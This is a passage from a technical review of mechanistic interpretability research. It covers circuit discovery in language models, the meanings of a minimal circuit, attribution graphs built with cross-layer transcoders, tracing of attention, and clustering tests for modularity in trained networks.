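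There is no agreed standard for how large a circuit should be. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the smallest circuit it finds with at least 85 percent faithfulness. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) first gave every circuit in Qwen3-8B the same share of the edges, 2.5 percent. Some of these circuits could also solve maths tasks that hadn't been used to find them. This happened less with the smallest circuits that reached 85 percent faithfulness, so the 2.5 percent circuits had probably included edges they didn't need.

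### Small circuits made of neurons

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the difference in size between neuron circuits and autoencoder circuits came from what earlier studies counted as a neuron.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The four sentence types include harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers", where the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each type, they ranked the nodes using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. They then kept the highest-ranked nodes, set the rest to their average values, and scored the resulting model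 on 40 new pairs.

Earlier studies built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, the numbers just before the layer's second matrix, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, so a single activation can do a specific job. The second matrix then spreads each activation over thousands of output coordinates. Even if only one neuron mattered, a circuit made of output coordinates might need most of them to preserve that neuron's effect.

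When the researchers ranked neurons and autoencoder features by integrated gradients, the neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits. They therefore switched to RelP, which holds attention patterns, normalisation and part of each activation function fixed at their values for the current prompt. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Without the halving, signals of 3 and 4 would each be credited with their full product of 12, for a total of 24. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and its estimates were better. With it, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did about as well as features. The researchers used RelP's approximations only to rank the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

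The connections between these neurons are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and removed the weakest edges. They reached just over 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, an average of 100 per neuron. If those edges were spread at random over the model's 32 layers, they would form more than 10²⁰ paths. So a circuit with few nodes can still have far too many paths to study one by one.

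Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question. Another AI system had written descriptions of the neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

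They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

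This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism, because the researchers chose them by hand and left out 234 others that passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A circuit for learning from examples

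*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a task in which many heads share the work. A prompt lists up to twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model has to learn what the labels mean from the prompt and then label a new sentence.

In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads in later layers attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence. Other heads convert the readers' output into logits. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract the readers' bias towards the most recent label.

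Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Switching off the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats, but switching off 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. Switching off 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

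The model needs so many heads partly because each adds at most 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven. The readers also seem to carry different information. When Gao and Gao switched off 17 of 20 readers and amplified the other three fourfold, they recovered about half of the loss with one kind of label and very little with another.

They then tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of every head outside the circuit at the end of the prompt. They first replaced them with average outputs from ordinary text. The circuit failed, but so did random sets of heads, so the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. When they instead used outputs from similar prompts with the same two labels, a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 percent of the margin, while random heads kept almost none.

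Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are real words. The resulting circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model, with a margin of 1.44 nats instead of 0.55 on one set of prompts, because the heads they had switched off mostly pushed the output away from the right answer. The circuit is enough to do the task, but it doesn't closely reproduce the model's behaviour. The test also left every head on at earlier positions in the prompt, where the model records the classes.

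### Circuit size and model size

The table compares circuits from models with between 124 million and 13 billion parameters.

| Task and source | Model | Counted units | Size of circuit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 26 of 144 | 18% |
| Indirect object at 90% faithfulness, Elimadi | GPT-2 small | Edges between heads and MLP layers | 4,000 of 32,491 | 12% |
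| Later year, ACDC | GPT-2 small | Edges between heads and MLP layers | 68 of about 32,000 | 0.2% |
| Labelling sentences, Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B | Attention heads | 189 of 1,152 | 16% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | About 200, from 459,000 per token | Below 0.05% |
| Logical expressions, Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Not given as a count here | Below 0.04% |

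The circuits found in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-4B contain a similar share of each model's heads, although Qwen3-4B has about 30 times as many parameters. But the tasks and tests differ too much to show how circuits grow with model size. The choice of units and the required faithfulness change the share far more than model size does.

### When different circuits pass the same test

Even a small circuit with perfect faithfulness may be only part of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network whose one input, X, is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The table shows what happens when the nodes outside a proposed circuit are set to 0.

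| Circuit | Y when X is 0 | Y when X is 1 | Y when X is 0 but A is set to 1 | Y when X is 0 but B is set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone and B alone both match the model. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because each has one node and A and B play the same role in the network. The tests in the last two columns distinguish them. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model in every test.

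Completeness would also reveal the problem here, because B still does the whole task with A switched off. The circuit with only A therefore has a completeness of 1, the worst possible score. But in a slightly larger network, faithfulness and completeness can both fail to reveal the problem. Suppose three nodes copy X and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Any two nodes have perfect faithfulness, and the third can't do the task alone, so completeness is perfect too. Three different circuits get perfect scores, and each leaves out a node that the model uses in the same way as the others.

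Something similar happens in trained networks. "Dead Salmons" reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Many circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and small size. The paper's title refers to an experiment in which standard statistical methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish's brain scans. The paper recommends running the same search on randomised versions of a model, and reporting every circuit that fits instead of picking one.

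Additional interventions can rule out some of these circuits, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which ones are needed. One demanding option is adversarial ablation, which switches off whichever supposedly unimportant parts change the output most. Circuits can fail stricter tests even in models trained to have few connections.

### Parts that take over when others are off

In the two-pathway example, switching off A has no effect because B does the same job. Real models can also change how they work when a part is switched off. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that normally don't copy the right name to the output, but start doing so when the usual heads are switched off. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

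Self-repair makes important parts look unimportant. It also makes the result of a greedy search depend on the order in which the search tests the parts. In the two-pathway network, a search that tests A first removes it without changing the output. B is now essential, so the search keeps it and returns a circuit with only B. A search that tests B first returns a circuit with only A.

Testing edges one at a time caused problems even in the tiny transformer that Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. The model has two layers and 23 edges, and it learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Gibson and colleagues set each edge in turn to its average value, kept the edges with the largest effects, and then checked whether adding or removing edges improved the circuit.

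This worked well for a model that had memorised 32 chains. But models that had memorised 64 or 128 chains performed poorly when restricted to the circuit, and adding edges back improved them only gradually. The researchers' broader explanation, that the second attention layer produces a vector identifying the chain, still held for these models. When the researchers copied this vector from one sequence to another, the models predicted as if the second sequence came from the first one's chain. An explanation can therefore be right about a main step even when the list of edges is incomplete.

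### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

"Minimal" can also mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network with two inputs, x and y, and six parts. The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

- Part 1 outputs y.
- Parts 2 and 3 each output x.
- Parts 4 and 5 each output the XOR of x and y.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

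Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the whole network outputs y. Each circuit below also outputs y and is minimal in a different sense.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
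| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 pass the test of removing one part at a time, but parts 2 and 3 can be removed together. Parts 2 and 4 pass the stricter test, but they compute y indirectly, and a researcher might mistake this for the network's only method.

Stronger guarantees take longer to establish. Ignoring constant factors, a search over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would need about 15 tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit and up to a billion to find a locally minimal one. A single greedy pass can find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a working circuit fail. This condition may not hold in language models, because adding brake heads can make a circuit worse in Qwen3-4B.

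*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also tests whether circuits keep working when inputs change slightly. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits chosen by testing sample images had 12.6 neurons on average. Only 19 percent of these circuits stayed close to the full network's output throughout a small range around those images. A search that required proof of this closeness found circuits with 15.8 neurons on average, and all of these circuits met the requirement. Each search with proof took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for each search without it. Methods for proving such guarantees can't yet handle large language models.

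### How narrow the tasks are

A circuit can also fail on prompts that seem similar to the ones used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a simple form of gradient attribution to find indirect object circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found using sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the model with everything switched off. Since this circuit barely worked even on sentences with two people, the problem was partly the search method or the size limit.

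Most of these tasks also involve a choice between two answers, such as two names, two verb forms or two labels. Researchers compare prompts that differ only in the information needed for that choice. As with the masks over singular directions, the parts outside the circuit can still supply whatever the prompts have in common. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit only had to determine which name comes next, because the rest of the model could supply the information that the next word should be a name. Explaining why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all would require a test that removes this information too, and probably a larger circuit.

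## Attribution graphs of language models

An attribution graph maps the active features that led to a model's next token on a single prompt, and how strongly those features affected one another. Researchers found the circuits in the previous section by first choosing a task, usually one with two competing answers, but they can build an attribution graph without a second prompt or a guess about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model.

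### Replacing the MLP layers

To trace how one sparse autoencoder feature affects a later one, a researcher has to follow its effect through thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this. It is an auxiliary network much like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out. It has a long list of features, few of them active at once, and each feature has an encoder and a decoder vector:

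activation = JumpReLU(encoder · input)

predicted output = sum of (activation × decoder) over all features

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If a feature's threshold is 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 0 and a value of 1.5 stays at 1.5.

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 5 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 5. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

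These numbers are low partly because Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token, to keep the graphs readable. The share of the model's behaviour that is preserved at that level is better evidence about the model itself. When they replaced all the MLP layers with the transcoder's predictions, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

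### From features to a graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation at the original model's values. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

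The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and "error nodes", which stand for the corrections. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. The strength of an edge is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target. If the target's other edges contribute 2 and −0.5, its total input is 3, and JumpReLU then determines whether the target is active.

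Each weight is itself a sum over all the paths from the source to the target that go through attention heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. If there are ten attention layers between two features and each has 12 heads, there are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, such paths, even before counting the token positions they could pass through. With the attention patterns frozen, all these paths are linear, so a single gradient calculation adds them up.

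Even 88 active features at one token position form about 28 trillion paths if they are spread evenly over the research model's 17 MLP layers. The graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

### How the model completes an acronym

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model couldn't have memorised its acronym.

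The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position. These promote features for saying "DA" and "DAG", which raise the score of the final answer. Each word also affects the answer directly, through attention heads alone. Other features represent that the current text is inside an acronym. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

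This description already simplifies the graph. It combines three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers grouped such features by hand into "supernodes". They tested the groups in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

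Tests like this are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers froze the attention patterns, which made a feature's direct effect on the next feature almost certain to match the graph. The tests mainly show whether the effects continue through later features to the output. Some groups of features also required much stronger interventions. Suppressing the group for the letter A changed the answer only slightly until the researchers multiplied its activations by −5.

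### Pruning the graph

To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They first take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then scale the weights so that those into each node add up to 1. If the edges into the output have weights of 6, −3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature that supplies half the input to the node with the 0.6 share has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along that path. The matrix formula for adding up paths gives each node's total influence. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains.

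This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For example, a graph with 2,000 nodes and a million edges has an average of 500 edges into each node, so tracing back three steps from the output gives about 125 million routes. After pruning, it has 200 nodes with 10 incoming edges each on average, and the same three steps give about 1,000 routes.

Pruning usually lowers the graph's completeness by about 20 percent. Completeness measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from tokens and features in the graph, rather than from error nodes or nodes that pruning removed. The table shows the trade-off for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA".

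| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A few dozen nodes can therefore account for most of the important steps on one short prompt, but the rest never becomes negligible. Going from 55 to 137 nodes still adds 13 points of completeness. The researchers publish simplified diagrams that leave out even more, and they didn't measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

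### Shorter paths and missing steps

Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path, weighted by strength, had 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. The model and the prompt were the same, so path length in these graphs depends partly on the type of transcoder.

Much of the difference comes from features that repeat across layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it, so a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers will use. The per-layer graph contained a path of seven edges consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in the first layer that write to all later layers.

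Shorter paths also lose less influence to error nodes. A second score, the replacement score, counts only the influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the two kinds of graph had similar completeness, 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Small losses that compound at each step roughly explain this gap. Losing 20 percent of the influence at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60 percent, while losing 22 percent at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40 percent.

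But merging repeated steps can hide steps the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. For example, suppose a network first computes whether a or b is on and whether c or d is on, and then computes whether both conditions are true. Nine of the 16 possible inputs satisfy both conditions. A cross-layer transcoder could have one feature for each of these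 nine inputs and write the answer without using the intermediate results.

The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4. The penalty can therefore be lower when one early feature writes the results of several steps than when each step has its own feature.

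### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out the most important step in some prompts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original type of graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of the predicted one. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", and finding the word to attend to is the main thing an induction head does.

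Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention scores to attribution graphs. They split each score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs, and the researchers look at the pairs with the largest contributions.

Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carry each edge. Two distant features can be connected through an exponentially growing number of head combinations, too many to list separately. To avoid this problem, they placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one head at a time. However, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear with this method, so these edges may describe only the prompt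 at hand.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new graph shows two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because "Sally" has features for first names and "Aunt" has features for titles that come before names. These heads add the information that Sally is an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally". When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could match, the model named other aunts instead. The researchers had to remove it in 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads compensate, because changing fewer than half as many heads was enough when the attention patterns of the rest were frozen.

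The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish right from wrong sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

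Error nodes still block some explanations. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features, but they couldn't fully trace how the model had decided which answer was correct. Computing a graph can also be slow, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that making a model's attention sparse cut the time per graph from hours to minutes.

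### Features that switch on and off

A graph should also predict what happens when someone changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the features in the same order. This supports using the graphs to judge which features matter. The graphs predict exact effects less accurately because errors build up, as described earlier, and these errors distorted the size of an effect more than its direction.

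One possible reason is that a standard graph contains only features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would have been active without this suppression. The graph doesn't show them unless the researcher adds them.

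Changing one feature can also change which others are active. Li (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using three small Pythia models and autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Suppose three features score 5, 3.1 and 3, and the autoencoder keeps two. If the second feature's score falls by 0.2, the third feature replaces it. This small change cuts the second feature's activation from 3.1 to 0 and raises the third's from 0 to 3.

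In five pairs of such autoencoders, switching off one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In one pair, a standard graph predicted the new activations with a typical error of 74 percent of the true change. The error fell to 12 percent when Li used the same graph to predict all the scores and then selected the highest ones again.

However, Li's improved prediction of the features gave a worse prediction of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the residual stream than actually occurred. Some of the switching therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's cutoff, not the model. In another pair of autoencoders, whose features fade smoothly to zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change. Cross-layer transcoders with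 JumpReLU also have sudden cutoffs, so they may have a similar problem, but Li didn't test them.

### How often the graphs explain a prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

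In one successful analysis, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route. Almost every prompt studied had several mechanisms working in parallel. The model also sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined.

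Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, even for fairly simple prompts. Many of the active features are obvious but necessary, such as those representing that a prompt is about numbers. Attribution graphs fail on other prompts because the features don't capture them at all. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

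Other laboratories have repeated the work on smaller, open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations, describes replications that reproduced many of the original findings and produced mostly sensible graphs, although error nodes still often hid the important steps. In one experiment on GPT-2, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, which shows that a transcoder that copies a model's behaviour better doesn't always give a more complete graph.

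*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on GPT-2 small's later-year task, for which researchers had already identified important neurons. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, of which an average of 79 were active per token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59 percent of the time. In the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", Goodfire found relevant features, including several that promote larger numbers.

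The results were less clean than those of the neuron study. One of the strongest features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the first year, and another affected the answer only when the first year was 1711. One influential feature even promoted small numbers. Goodfire had chosen these features using a single prompt, and several prompts might have given cleaner results.

A person may need one to two hours to label and group the features of a single graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this for graphs of Gemma-2 2B, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a small graph. The labeling model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Strengthening these groups made the right answer more likely, and switching them off made it less likely. On arithmetic, though, the labels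 were too coarse to reveal the known mechanism.

Patel and colleagues also generated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another language model selected the 10 that seemed most interesting, and the researchers found two of these worth presenting. They didn't review the other 990, so the success rate for all 1,000 is unknown. The 97 percent isn't a general success rate, because the researchers already knew what to look for in the questions about capitals.

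### From single prompts to the whole model

Even if every prompt has a small graph, the model as a whole may be too complicated to explain. A transcoder with 10 million features has about 50 trillion possible pairs of features. If each pruned graph had 2,000 edges and no two prompts shared any, a million prompts would use 2 billion edges. That is 0.004 percent of the possible pairs, so the network would be extremely sparse, but nobody could read the full list. A readable explanation would require the same edges, or at least the same kinds of edges, to recur across many prompts.

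Some mechanisms recur across contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features in sums and in very different texts that require adding numbers. The model also has features that work across languages. Similarly, the same heads check both the colour of a banana and the result of a sum.

However, transcoders often divide one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Two graphs can therefore look different even if the model does the same thing on both prompts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the variety among graphs comes from the model.

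Researchers can also skip the prompts and study the weights between features directly. As described earlier, many of these weights are interference between features that are never active together. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights in a sample from the research model, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by how active the source feature tends to be when the target is active:

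adjusted weight = weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

The adjusted weight between two features is zero if they are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections. But it also ranked some connections with extremely small weights highly because their features are often active together. The result therefore depends heavily on the text as well as on the network.

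The approach worked best on a narrow subject, addition. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the research model, 2,931 features were prominent on such sums. Most connections between the addition features then made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted features for results ending in 5. These connections apply to many prompts because they hold across many sums.

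Even this may not be the simplest description of how models add. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report compares each graph to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders break the helix into many features that resemble entries in a lookup table, so a single rule can look like a long list of special cases. Combining the graphs of many prompts might reveal such rules, but the report lists how to do this as an open question.

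## Tests for modules in trained networks

Some researchers look for modules by finding clusters in a network's wiring, while others test whether different tasks use different parts of the network. Specialisation isn't enough to show that most paths stay inside one module, because neurons used for separate tasks can still have strong links between them.

### Two scores for clusters

Suppose the links in a network have a total weight of 100, and we divide the nodes into two groups. Links inside each group have a weight of 45, and links between the groups have a weight of 10. The normalised cut adds up the share of each group's link weight that leaves the group:

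normalised cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / weight at the group's nodes)

The weight at a group's nodes counts each internal link twice, once for each end. Here it is 2 × 45 + 10 = 100, so a tenth of each group's weight leaves it. The normalised cut adds these shares for the two groups, giving 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Dividing it by the number of groups gives the average share that leaves, 10 percent.

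The Newman-Girvan score, Q, compares the weight inside groups with what we would expect if the links were random:

Q = share of weight inside groups − Σ (group's share of all link ends)²

In the example, 90 percent of the weight is inside groups. Each group has half of the link ends, so random links would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 percent inside. Q is therefore 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| Share of weight between the two groups | Normalised cut | Q |
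| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50%, as expected by chance | 1 | 0 |

One of Q's known faults is that its maximum depends on the number of groups. With equal groups and no links between them, Q is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean two completely separate groups, or ten equal groups with 40 percent of the total weight on links between groups.

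Q can also be high in a network with no real modules. A ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no natural place to divide. But cutting the ring into ten equal arcs puts 90 percent of the links inside groups, compared with 10 percent expected by chance, so Q is 0.8. Researchers therefore need to compare a network's score with those of random networks.

In large networks, the grouping with the highest Q can merge modules that are clearly separate, a problem known as the resolution limit. Suppose 30 equal clusters form a ring, and links between neighbouring clusters carry a tenth of the total weight. Treating each cluster as its own group gives a Q of 0.87, but merging neighbours into 15 pairs gives 0.88.

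Layers cause a further problem for both scores. Suppose a network has six equally wide layers, each linked only to the next, with the same total weight between each adjacent pair. If the first three layers form one group and the last three another, only 20 percent of the weight crosses between the groups, and Q is 0.3, yet every path from input to output crosses between them. To reduce the number of paths, modules have to run side by side through the layers. The five communities of GPT-2 heads described earlier span most of the model's layers, but that alone doesn't show how much passes between them.

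### Clusters in image classifiers

Daniel Filan and colleagues applied the normalised cut to small image classifiers in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90 percent of its weights. An algorithm then divided the neurons into four groups with as low a normalised cut as it could find.

The researchers also made 320 random versions of every network by shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same weights, so a lower cut in the original couldn't come from sparsity alone. The table shows the average share of weight leaving a group, which is the normalised cut divided by four. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

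| Images | Dropout | Trained networks | Shuffled versions | Networks with a lower cut than all 320 shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

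Most of these networks are more modular than expected by chance, but the differences are small. Five of the ten networks trained on photographs without dropout were less modular than all their shuffled versions. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Learning seems to contribute to the clusters. Networks trained on random images with random labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffled versions when they couldn't learn the labels. With a smaller set of random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had a lower cut than every shuffled version.

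*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced this work with a broader study that used 12 groups instead of four. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each had a lower cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on small photographs mostly did no better than their shuffled versions, except for some trained with both pruning and dropout.

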